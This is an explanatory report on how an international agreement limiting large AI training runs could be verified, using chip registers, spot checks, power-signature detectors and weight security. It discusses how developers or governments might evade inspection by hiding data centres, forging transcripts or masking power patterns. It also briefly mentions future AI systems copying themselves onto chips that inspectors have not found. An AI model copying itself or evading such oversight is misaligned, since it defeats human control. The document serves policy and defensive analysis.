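The claim that large runs leave physical traces is better supported. Baker and colleagues compare the inputs a developer needs by how specialised they are and how much space they take up. Advanced chips are specialised and take up a lot of space. Algorithms are specialised but fit on a drive, as does training data. Generating electricity takes large power plants, but most electricity goes to other uses, so a verifier who tracked it would have to examine a lot of unrelated activity.

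The supply of chips is also unusually concentrated. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good that nuclear exporters control, while some steps in making advanced chips have only one supplier. But chips do not emit radiation that a border guard could detect, and they leave no traces that an inspector could collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth.

An observer who spots a data centre still learns little about what its owner is doing inside. A developer can also spread a training run over several sites, which would make each one less conspicuous. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden data centres.

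The least controversial premise is that weights are easy to copy, though Shavit's remark about consumer graphics cards is out of date. The largest models now take up terabytes, far more than such a card can hold, and Ansari notes that their size may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to detect. But a few terabytes still fit on drives small enough to carry in a bag, and an inspector who found several copies of a model would have no way of ruling out others.

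Baker and colleagues explain why it is not enough for inspectors to test the models that companies offer to the public, even though the number of copies would not matter for such tests. A government might use a model only in secret, for instance to run cyberattacks. A dishonest developer might recognise the inspectors' questions and have the model behave well for them. The tests would also reveal little about how the developer had trained the model.

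Monitoring training avoids these problems. A verifier who knew about every large training run would know about every model that required one, including secret models, but would not know how many copies of each existed.

The weakest premise is that controlling creation prevents most of the harm. Suppose inspectors stop nineteen out of twenty forbidden runs. If these were batches of enriched uranium, the one that got through might be enough for a bomb or two, but the weights from one training run could go to thousands of people. Easy copying is the main reason for watching training, and it also makes each missed run much more harmful.

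This may overstate the danger from a government that has trained a model in secret. Such a government would have good reason to guard the weights, since a leak would help its rivals and might expose the violation. The risk of wide copying is greater for models that companies release openly or that thieves pass on. Shavit regarded the spread of trained models as a separate major problem and did not try to solve it.

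Some dangerous models would also already exist when an agreement began, so Pakistan's complaint about the cutoff treaty applies here too. A country with the best models could stop all training, as the agreement required, and keep using the models it had. It could even run more copies of them, up to the limit of its chips, whereas a country can't enlarge a stock of plutonium by copying it.

### Chips and weights in nuclear terms

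Training corresponds to uranium enrichment in this argument, and finished weights correspond to nuclear weapons. This analogy only summarizes the reasoning, and the researchers use different comparisons.

In an appendix on the "compute-uranium analogy", Sastry and colleagues compare how AI models and enriched uranium are produced. Training uses factory-made chips to produce a model below or above some level of capability, much as enrichment turns mined uranium into low or high enriched uranium. Chips correspond to uranium in this comparison, but a footnote concedes that the material being processed is data and that chips do the processing. A chip is then more like a centrifuge, and a data centre like an enrichment plant.

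The table compares these versions with two others, weights as finished weapons and weights as blueprints.

| Comparison | What is scarce | What is used up | What can be copied | Where civilian and military use part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips as uranium | Advanced chips, which few companies can make; many countries have uranium ore | Uranium, in reactors and bombs; chips survive training | Neither | Uranium: at enrichment. Chips: in what they compute |
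| Chips as centrifuges | Both machines, but especially advanced chips | Machine time | Neither | In how the operator uses the machine |
| Weights as enriched material | Enriched uranium; for weights, only the first copy | Enriched uranium; never weights | Weights | Uranium: roughly, at a level of enrichment. Weights: at no agreed level |
| Weights as finished weapons | Warheads, because fissile material is scarce; for weights, only the chips to run them | A warhead, when it explodes; never weights | Weights | A warhead is military from the start; the same weights can serve both uses |
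| Weights as blueprints | Neither, after a leak | Neither | Both | Blueprints: in what someone builds. Weights: in what users do with the model |

The centrifuge is the best match for chips. The owner can use either machine for permitted or forbidden work, and each can do only so much in a given time. Suppose a company has 10,000 H100s and cannot explain what they did last month. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, they could have performed at most about 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of what a 10^26 FLOP training run needs. A verifier can therefore calculate the most computation the chips could have done, even without knowing what they were used for.

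Training has no equivalent of material accountancy, because it doesn't use up the data and the weights have no fixed quantity, so the verifier has to find out what computations the chips ran.

None of the comparisons fits weights well. Blueprints come closest in how easily they can be copied, but Sastry and colleagues point out that access to information about weapon designs has often not been enough to produce a bomb. The builder still needs fissile material. Released weights are almost ready to use, because the developer has already done the hard part, the training, and someone with moderate expertise can use the model without repeating it.

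### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Some critics think the whole comparison is a mistake. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it requires no input that governments can keep from others, and that its strategic value is a matter of degree.

The commentary acknowledges that chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material, but cites reports of large-scale smuggling to China and predicts that Chinese companies will eventually catch up. Better algorithms may also reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

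These are serious problems for anyone who wants to keep AI out of other countries' hands. They matter less for verification, which does not require exclusion. The IAEA inspects enrichment plants in countries that legally own their centrifuges, and an agreement between the United States and China would cover two countries that already have many chips. Exclusion still matters indirectly, because a country with its own chip factories could supply an undeclared data centre, and inspectors would then need access to the factories too. Ansari argues that chip manufacturing may not stay concentrated enough for such controls for much longer.

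The point about strategic value is harder to answer. According to the commentary, even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. The IAEA can base its inspections on the amount of material that might make one bomb. Training compute has no comparable threshold, so negotiators would have to choose one and defend it.

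Gradual value helps a verifier because missing a run slightly over the limit is no disaster if the run brings only a slight benefit. But this holds only if capabilities increase smoothly, and Shavit was worried about frontier models acquiring new capabilities that society had no time to prepare for. The commentary itself acknowledges that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, though it describes the idea as unproven.

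Because AI has many uses, the critics conclude that governments should rely on standards and existing regulators, as they do in civil aviation. Shavit drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that useful and dangerous training look alike from outside, so governments need inspections to avoid restricting both. The two positions are partly compatible, since a country could leave medical AI to its medical regulator and still agree with a rival to limit the largest training runs. They conflict over how to enforce such an agreement, because aviation standards were not designed for a government that wants to break them in secret.

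A more general defence is that the comparison does not have to be close. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many use the comparison to think through a problem or to learn from failures. Neither use requires the two technologies to be alike. On this reading, Sastry and colleagues mainly borrow the logic of controlling an input, not the IAEA's methods. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) similarly argues that AI and nuclear weapons are more different than alike, but that making either one takes finite physical inputs.

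This is a reasonable answer to the critics, but if AI proposals use only the logic of nuclear controls, their advocates cannot also cite the nuclear track record as support. Sastry and colleagues find it encouraging that nuclear controls have coincided with slow proliferation and no nuclear terrorism, but it is hard to say how much of that is due to inspections and how much to deterrence or the difficulty of making a bomb. The cost of enriching uranium has also never fallen nearly as fast as the amount of compute needed to train equally capable models. Decades of successful safeguards are therefore weak evidence that a limit on large training runs would remain useful for even ten years.

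## Why copies of model weights cannot be counted

When uranium goes missing from an enrichment plant, inspectors find less material than the records show. Suppose they kept similar records of model weights. A developer declares five copies of a model, and the inspectors find five. They also confirm that each file is the declared model by computing its hash, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. That night an employee copies one of the files and takes the copy home. The next day the inspectors still find five copies, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

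The hashes showed that the five declared copies were genuine, but could not show that no others existed. With uranium, a shortfall in the material balance at a declared plant is a sign that somebody has an undeclared stock elsewhere. Copying a file leaves the original intact, so there is no shortfall for inspectors to find.

### One terabyte and 25 kilograms

A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open-weight models at around that size. A terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. It is 8×10^12 bits, so a link that carries 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary in a data centre, transfers it in about 13 minutes. The same link needs about an hour and a half for a 7-terabyte model, which is Nesov's guess for the size of the Claude Opus 4 series.

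The IAEA's significant quantity of uranium-235 is 25 kilograms. In uranium enriched to 90 per cent, it comes with about 3 kilograms of other uranium, and the metal would fill about a litre and a half, so it is not very hard to carry either. But removing it leaves the operator's stock 25 kilograms short, and replacing it means enriching more than 5 tonnes of natural uranium, whereas making a second copy of the model takes only another 13 minutes.

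Developers also routinely make many copies. Barnett points out that a large training run keeps many instances of the weights on different chips and saves many checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. Once the model is in use, the developer loads it onto every group of chips that serves customers. An inspector would struggle to decide which copies to count, and counting them would be harder still.

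Altered copies make counting harder, because compressing a model or fine-tuning it slightly changes its hash but may leave its behavior almost the same. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers are working on ways to put identifying marks in weights and to infer whether one model descends from another. Making the marks survive changes to the model is an open problem. Even a perfect method would only identify files that inspectors had already found.

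### Proving that a model is gone

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could watch a missile being destroyed and know that the other side had one fewer. Inspectors could also watch a developer erase every declared drive, then fill the drives with random data and read it back to be confident that nothing else was left on them. But they still would not know whether somebody had a copy of the weights on an undeclared drive in a desk.

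Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". Even a government that had deleted a dangerous model might have no way to convince its rivals, who would then have a reason to keep their own.

Tamper-proof records of every copy, starting with the training run, would make copies easier to count. But Barnett notes that attackers might extract weights from the hardware using physical signals that chips give off as they run. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outside thief, because the developer owns the chips and controls the building.

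Inspectors have a better chance of keeping track of the weights if they arrive before training begins. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights from leaving a data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely. This resembles sealing a cylinder of uranium straight after measuring it. The inspectors would not need to count the copies inside if they could watch every way out. This comes too late for an older model, whose weights may have left before monitoring began.

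The fourth premise, that checking stocks gives little assurance, holds for counting files. Guarding a new model from its first day might give much more assurance, but inspectors would have to know about the training run in advance.

### How developers protect their weights

Weights that a developer keeps private are the easiest for a verifier to deal with, because few people can access them and the developer does not want them to leak. The verifier mainly has to worry about copies that the developer has hidden. If the weights are stolen, even the developer may not know that another copy exists.

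The usual scale for weight security has five levels, which RAND, an American research institute, defined in 2024. Security level 1 (SL1) is meant to stop amateurs. SL5 should plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable hackers, who mostly work for governments. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) expects that companies may need help from their own country's security agencies to reach the top two levels.

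Companies have mostly aimed for weaker protection. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to protect its weights, mainly from sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. One control requires two people to approve access to the weights. The company also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are large, this limit gives defenders time to notice a theft. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte takes more than 11 days to copy out. Anthropic described these limits as preliminary and said it still had work to do on protecting against sophisticated insiders.

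Thiergart and colleagues would build the limit into hardware, so that it holds even if attackers take over the software. Weights would stay in isolated "weight enclaves", each in a single building, and staff would have to carry any transfer above the limit out on encrypted drives. As the draft standard notes, this assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that must leave. That assumption is reasonable for a model used only for a company's own research, but less safe for a popular product. A service that sends its users 10 megabytes of text per second sends a terabyte in little more than a day, and a thief who compressed the weights would need to send even less.

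The standard is a first draft that aims to enable leading developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Much of the equipment does not exist yet. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what mattered most. The top ten priorities included protecting weights while chips are using them and building a tamper-proof hardware module to hold them. The first priority was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI, which suggests that these leaders did not expect companies to keep such attackers out by themselves.

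Progress has been slow partly because of cost. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that recommends SL4 for models able to automate AI research, but only if the whole field adopts it. A company that paid for SL4 when its competitors did not would slow its own work, and thieves could still take a similar model from a competitor.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of anyone stealing a model's weights. Thefts could still have happened without becoming public, because the victim would still have its weights and a government that had stolen a model would have strong reason to keep quiet.

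Better security would help any agreement by reducing the number of stolen copies. But companies design these measures to protect a developer from outsiders, and a verifier also has to consider a developer that cheats. A rival government cannot rely on a limit on outgoing data if the developer can switch it off. Verification would require that both sides inspect the hardware that enforces the limit and that neither can change it alone, much as the IAEA and the host state jointly seal sensitive drawings at an enrichment plant.

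### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is public, so an inspector can download and test it like anyone else. But nobody can find out who has a copy or what they are doing with it.

Open-weight models have improved quickly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched a leading OpenAI model on several tests. That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The largest recent releases are the models of about a terabyte that Barnett describes, including the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who believe that China's adoption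 of open weights is narrowing its gap with the United States.

Smaller models spread even more easily. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, many of them modified versions of other models. Free programs let people run compressed versions on their own computers, where no cloud company can see how the models are used. When Alibaba released its Qwen3.5 models in February 2026, compressed versions for home use were also available.

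Websites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it and pass it on. Sharing weights privately is only somewhat safer. Barnett thinks that authorities might be able to stop a small group from spreading a model further, but that it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody in the group had made another copy.

Privacy specialists face the same difficulty, because a model can memorise personal data that someone may later ask to have erased. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), which discusses European guidelines on anonymous data, treats weights as a release that the provider cannot withdraw, even when only a known partner has received them. The provider therefore has to judge the risk from evidence gathered before the release. An arms-control agreement that forbade developers from publishing models above a certain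 level of capability would face the same problem, because a violation would be easy to see but impossible to undo.

### What an agreement could say about existing models

Nobody could verify that developers had obeyed an order to delete their most capable models. A ban on using the models would require inspectors to watch every group of chips large enough to run one. Barnett's plan, which builds on the 2025 draft treaty, would instead stop training above a compute threshold and let people go on using existing models. Barnett argues that this would also make an agreement easier to accept, because people would keep the benefits they already get from AI.

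Countries with weaker models could object to an agreement that stops the largest training runs but leaves existing models alone, much as Pakistan objects to a cutoff treaty that leaves existing stocks of fissile material alone. Their complaint would be stronger than Pakistan's in one respect. A lead of less than a year does not last long while everyone is still training, but under the agreement the country in front would keep its lead for as long as the agreement lasted, or at least until others caught up by permitted means.

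A country without a frontier model can download a model that is perhaps a year behind, but a country without plutonium has no similar way to get it. The gap between a country with a frontier model and one without is therefore smaller than the gap between a state with thousands of warheads and a state with none.

Governments could still declare their existing models, giving each model's hash, test results, and the locations of its weights. Inspectors could check the declared models and compare the list with old records of chip purchases and electricity use. If a large data centre had run at full power for four months and no model on the list accounted for it, they could ask what it had been used for. Inspectors might discover a missing model from such records, as they discovered undeclared plutonium production from samples in North Korea, but they could not learn from them how many copies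 of the model existed.

The exemption also depends on when the agreement begins. Barnett defends it by arguing that no existing model is "catastrophically dangerous". The term covers models that could cause a disaster directly, models that someone could modify to do so, and models that could substantially help to build a dangerous successor. According to Thiergart and colleagues, OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. If a company trained such a model before the agreement took effect, the exemption would protect the kind of model the agreement was meant to prevent.

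### Chips limit how many copies can run

A good objection to worrying about copies is that weights do nothing unless someone runs them on chips, and chips cannot be copied. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them and in practice perhaps 16. Someone with 1,000 H100s could store a million copies of the file but run only about 60 at once. On this view, inspectors can ignore the files and count the chips, which Ansari argues are easier than trained models to detect, measure and keep out of the wrong hands.

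Gomes takes this position on open-weight models. Since governments cannot recall the files, Gomes proposes that chips verifiably report what they are running, backed by penalties and international oversight. Gomes also warns that restricting access to models without offering a supervised alternative may push people towards smuggled chips and unmonitored providers.

The objection is correct about large-scale use, but chips impose only a loose limit. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run, so a hidden stock far too small for training could still run many copies. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a small fraction of the world's AI compute could fall within a verification system's margin of error. If inspectors lost track of 1 per cent of the largest known data centre's computing power, about 7,000 H100s' worth, the missing chips could run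 more than 400 copies of the terabyte model.

Smuggling produces gaps of a similar size. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and which the US Department of Justice has since broken up. If each chip cost $30,000, that is about 5,300 chips, enough to run more than 300 copies. Each copy can also serve many users at once.

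Whether a few hundred copies matter depends on the harm. A government automating its AI research would want to run as many copies as it could, and would need even more chips if each copy used more computation on each problem. Reading a whole population's messages or attacking thousands of computer networks separately would also take many copies. A rival with a few hundred hidden copies would be far behind one that used all its data centres openly. For harms like these, a verifier that knows where most of the chips are has a fairly good idea of the worst that could happen.

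Other harms need only one copy. A person trying to make a biological weapon might need a few weeks of advice from a model, and would do the rest of the work in a laboratory. The developer quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* thinks a leak of a model that could help make such weapons might be highly damaging, because defences against some of them are hard to build. It is less worried about models that help with cyberattacks, since defenders can use AI too and have time to adapt. But one copy might be enough to write malware that then spreads without the model's help.

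One copy is also enough to make others. Its owner can fine-tune it to remove its safeguards, or use its outputs to train a smaller model that runs on fewer chips. Barnett considers future systems that could obtain computing power and copy themselves without human help. They could still run only on the chips they obtained, but they would look for chips that inspectors had not found.

A government could also hide a single copy of a model, obey every rule about chips for years, then expel the inspectors and load the model onto all its declared data centres. It could have thousands of copies running within a day or so, limited only by the number of chips it owned. A government that expelled inspectors from its enrichment plant would still have to enrich the uranium and build the bomb.

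## Detecting and checking a large training run

A data centre with 100,000 AI chips is hard to hide. This is the main support for the second premise, that large training runs are costly and leave physical traces. But an inspector who has found the data centre still has to work out whether its chips are training a model. If they are, the inspector must also check that the run obeys the agreed rule, which is impossible to do from outside.

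### Shavit's chain of checks

Shavit's design starts with a register of who owns each chip. Monitors would count chips at the factories that make them and follow them through cutting and packaging to their first owner. (In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make suitable chips.) If chips went missing on the way, the last company to hold them would be responsible. Owners would report any chips they later sold or that broke.

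Each chip would also keep a sparse log of its own work. Software built into the chip would pause it briefly at random times, on average once every ten days in Shavit's example, and record a hash of whatever part of a model was in its memory. The times have to be random so that the owner cannot prepare for them.

Inspectors would examine chips picked at random from the register, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number to confirm that the owner still has the chip, look for signs of tampering and read the log. For each hash of model weights in the log, the developer would have to produce a training transcript, which contains the training data in the order the model received it, the run's settings, and copies of the weights saved along the way. The training recorded in a genuine transcript produces weights that match the hash, and the transcript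 shows how much compute and what data the run used.

Inspectors need the register because a developer could otherwise own chips that they never sample. They also need the transcript, because nobody can tell from a hash alone whether it came from a large training run or a small one.

Scientists also use AI training chips for other heavy computing, such as climate models, and Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to detect which kind of work it was doing. Until someone finds one, owners would have to keep some chips outside the verification system even if it worked as designed, and inspectors could vouch only for the rest.

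### How many chips inspectors must examine

A large run uses thousands of chips, and inspectors need to find only one of them. Shavit's formula gives the number of chips they must examine. It is easier to read with one part written separately as q:

q = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm))

s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q) × Tm / T

The symbols mean:

- s: the number of chips to examine in each monitoring period
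- p: the desired probability of catching the run
- H: the compute of the run, in FLOP
- a: the FLOP that one chip can perform in a day
- T: the length of the run, in days
- C: the number of chips the inspected party owns (not compute, as in the earlier formula)
- f: the average number of hashes a chip logs per day
- Tm: the length of a monitoring period, in days
- q: the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in the run and logged a hash from it
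- e: the mathematical constant, about 2.718

Shavit's examples include a run of 9.9×10^24 FLOP by a developer with 100,000 H100s. At a rounded peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, an H100 can perform 8.64×10^19 FLOP in a day. Finishing the run in 30 days therefore takes at least 3,800 chips, or 3.8 per cent of the developer's total. A chip that logs a hash every ten days on average has a 95 per cent chance of logging at least one in 30 days. Multiplying 3.8 per cent by 95 per cent gives a q, the share of the developer's chips expected to have logged a hash from the run, of about 3.6 per cent.

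An inspector who examines one chip will therefore miss the run 96.4 per cent of the time, and one who examines 62 chips will miss it about 10 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching the run, inspectors must examine about 62 chips a month, or 760 a year. Shavit's table lists 771, a small difference consistent with using a common approximation for the logarithm.

The formula assumes that chips run at full speed. At a more realistic 40 per cent of peak, the developer would need about 9,500 chips for the same run, and examining 24 a month would be enough. If the developer stretched the run over a longer period, it would need fewer chips, but inspectors would have more months to find one. Shavit calculates that the developer's chance of escaping detection would improve by less than 5 per cent.

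Shavit also assumes that a hash from before the run reached the limit does not prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped there. The guarantee therefore covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit. Inspectors who want to catch smaller violations can halve H in the formula, which roughly doubles the number of chips they must examine.

The number of inspections needed also grows with the number of chips. Several owners could each contribute a few chips to a forbidden run, so an international verifier would have to treat all the world's chips as one pool. Shavit considered a future pool of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run of about 10^25 FLOP. Catching such a run with the same probability would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, the work would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280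 the IAEA had in 2021.

The actual number of chips has already passed ten million, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts it at 20.2 million. If all of these were as fast as an H100, catching a run the size of Grok 4's, one of today's largest, anywhere in the world would take only about 3,100 random inspections a year. Enforcing the 2025 draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, which would require catching much smaller runs, would take about 1.5 million inspections a year.

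### Finding chips that are not on the register

How well the formula works depends on C, the number of chips that inspectors know about. Building the register would be fairly easy for new chips, since so few factories make them. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

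A million H100s running at 40 per cent of peak could perform about 10^27 FLOP in a month, twice the compute used to train Grok 4. They would draw about a gigawatt of power, so it would be hard to put them all in one place. Still, a million chips is a large margin of error for an agreement to start with.

Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify the sites that house about 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large sites.

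Satellites can find large data centres mainly because of their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts and fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres with cooling towers outside, which few buildings of that size have. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container with nothing unusual on the outside. In one test, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their detection limit of about 10,000 H100s rests on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

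Electricity records have a similar limit. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres use more than 10 megawatts, but so do many smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A data centre using 100 kilowatts would be even harder to pick out among the millions of businesses that run refrigerators or other machines all night.

Running at 40 per cent of peak performance, 10,000 H100s would take about ten months to perform 10^26 FLOP. So a site small enough to escape detection by satellite could eventually complete a training run that only the largest developers could manage in early 2025.

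These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a data centre on the seabed could support a run on 100,000 H100s only under demanding conditions, partly because other countries would have a good chance of noticing the construction. It describes hidden sites on land as an easier option.

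Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail if dangerous models come to need less compute. Inspectors can monitor a known chip equally well in a group of 100 or 100,000, but a hidden group is harder to find the smaller it is. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend tracking new chips from the factory so that inspectors have to find hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins.

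### Training spread over several sites

A developer can also divide a run among several data centres. Scher and Thiergart worry that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run. Each group would use around 5 megawatts, half the minimum that satellites can reliably detect. Companies that train openly will probably keep most of their chips together because that is more efficient, but a government that wanted to break an agreement would have good reason to accept the inefficiency. Inspectors may therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

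Splitting a training run across many sites does much less to defeat the chip register. Under Shavit's proposal, inspectors choose chips from a list, so they don't need to know which buildings are part of the same run. Baker and colleagues make the same point about tracking chips from the factory, and also about whistleblowers, since a run on twenty sites needs staff at all twenty.

Training on consumer graphics cards would be a harder case, because they would not be on the register. Shavit notes that the H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with other chips, compared with 64 for a gaming card. Research in 2022 and 2023 suggested that people might be able to train large models over such slow links, though training would be substantially slower. Shavit thought that if this became practical, inspectors might have to look for data centres instead of chips, or regulate the switches that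 connect large numbers of machines.

As a safeguard, Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors limit how fast a group of chips (128, for example) can communicate with anything outside the group. The chips could communicate freely with each other. Text answers to users contain little data and would still get through, but the updates that chips exchange during training are far larger, so the group could not usefully join a bigger run. Inspectors would have to check the cables on site but would not have to see any code.

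### Telling training from other work

The chips in a training run all compute at the same time, exchange results and then compute again. The data centre's power use rises and falls with this cycle, about once a second. When chips answer users' requests, the work changes constantly as requests start and finish, so power use has no steady rhythm.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that looks for this rhythm in readings from a meter on a data centre's power supply. The rhythm drifts during a real run, for instance when one slow chip holds up all the others. A simple test for a fixed rhythm caught 98 per cent of simulated runs when the rhythm was steady but only 23 per cent when it drifted a lot. The new detector follows the drift and caught at least 96 per cent. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

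The detector also raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of the five-minute recordings that contained no large training run. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a data centre with no such run would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues reduced false alarms to about one data centre in a thousand by combining the recordings from a whole day.

They then tried eight ways an operator might disguise the rhythm. Nearly all failed against the new detector. The most effective hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings, but the detector still caught 87 per cent of these runs within a day. In a small experiment, a model trained this way also needed 93 per cent more compute to reach the same result. A government determined to train a forbidden model might still accept that. Watching for longer would not help much, because nearly all the runs that went undetected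 for a day showed too little of the rhythm for this test ever to catch them.

All of the power readings came from a simulation, with none from a real data centre with many chips, and the model in the experiment on costs had only 30 million weights. The detector looks for a regular pattern in power use, so other work with a similar cycle can set it off, and training in which the chips are not synchronised can go undetected. Operators may also install equipment that evens out their power use to help the electricity grid, which could remove the pattern. The verifier would then need another meter closer to the chips.

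Measuring closer to the chips gives more detail. Kimpson and colleagues cite one experiment in which a probe on a chip's power cable identified training with 97 per cent accuracy. Another used readings from the chips themselves and reached 98.2 per cent, but accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent when the hardest workloads were disguised. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the current supplied to an Nvidia H200. Such sensors would require far more access than one meter per building.

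Ansari warns that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling. The newer results don't settle this, because Kimpson and colleagues mainly tested whether they could tell training from inference. Ansari also describes programs that identified training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model by combining power use with network traffic and the activity of individual chips. Scher and Thiergart still expect classification to be difficult when the government being inspected is trying to mislead inspectors.

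A good meter would be useful for a data centre that has declared only inference, since any training there would be a violation. It would be much less useful where some training is allowed, because permitted fine-tuning would also set off the alarm, and inspectors could not tell from the alarm how large the run was.

### Checking a training transcript

To find out whether a declared run obeyed the rule, inspectors need to know what it computed. Repeating the whole run from the transcript would take as much computation as the original, so Shavit suggests repeating a few randomly chosen pieces. Inspectors would start from one saved copy of the weights, train on the data listed for the next stretch, and compare their result with the next saved copy. The two will not match exactly because small differences between machines build up, so inspectors have to allow a margin of error.

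Researchers developed this test to settle who had trained a model, and others have since shown that forged transcripts can pass the original version. An arms-control inspector has a harder problem, because a developer that has broken a rule has the true transcript to work from, while someone falsely claiming to have trained a model may have little more than the finished weights. The developer may also be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on the run.

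Shavit proposes several partial defences against forged training records. Every run would have to begin from random weights that inspectors can reproduce, so that a developer could not report one long run as several short ones. The developer could also record a hash of its data and settings before training starts, when it cannot yet know which weights the chips will log. Hashing the data in advance works poorly for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of the data during the run. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a forger could never be sure of passing.

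None of this is proof, and Shavit left a secure method to future research. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed tests for forged data and code among the open problems. The last check is therefore the weakest. Inspectors might find the right chip, read a genuine hash from it and then accept a false account of where the hash came from.

Commercial systems use similar spot checks in an easier setting. In *OVIG* (2026), a customer publishes the data and settings for a training run and hires another company to carry it out. A committee reruns randomly chosen parts of the training, and the customer pays only if every part checked passes. This setting is easier because the customer has specified the run in advance, whereas a government inspecting a rival's secret project has no independent description to compare with the transcript.

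Even a genuine transcript covers only one run. Scher and Thiergart would require each data centre to account for its chip-hours and show that too few remain unexplained to allow a forbidden run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to test such an account. A device would record a hash and the time of everything that enters or leaves the data centre. If inspectors later asked, the operator would have to show that its declared work produced exactly the recorded traffic. The proposal is meant to detect only undeclared work, so inspectors would still have to check whether the declared work was allowed.

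### Six layers of verification

Since no single method is reliable yet, Baker and colleagues propose using several at once. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself:

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a trustworthy record of what they run | Attackers have often broken such features, and the verifier may not trust the manufacturer |
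| Network taps | Separate devices copy some of the data that chips exchange and compare it with declared work | The best versions require new hardware next to the chips |
| Physical sensors | Meters estimate how much work the chips did, and trusted chips rerun samples of it | Estimates are imprecise, and forgeries may pass |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely, perhaps for a reward | A secret project may employ few people, all of them loyal |
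| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Security features in the chips would give the most exact information, but they are difficult to trust. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own chip security technology and a competitor's. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors avoid this problem because inspectors could add them to existing chips and replace them if they are faulty. However, precise results might require one device per chip, which would mean millions of devices.

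Methods that rely on people could start soonest. Large AI projects have employed many potential whistleblowers. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini. But these companies had no reason to keep their teams small. A government hiding a forbidden run would choose its staff carefully, and Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of engineers that such projects need.

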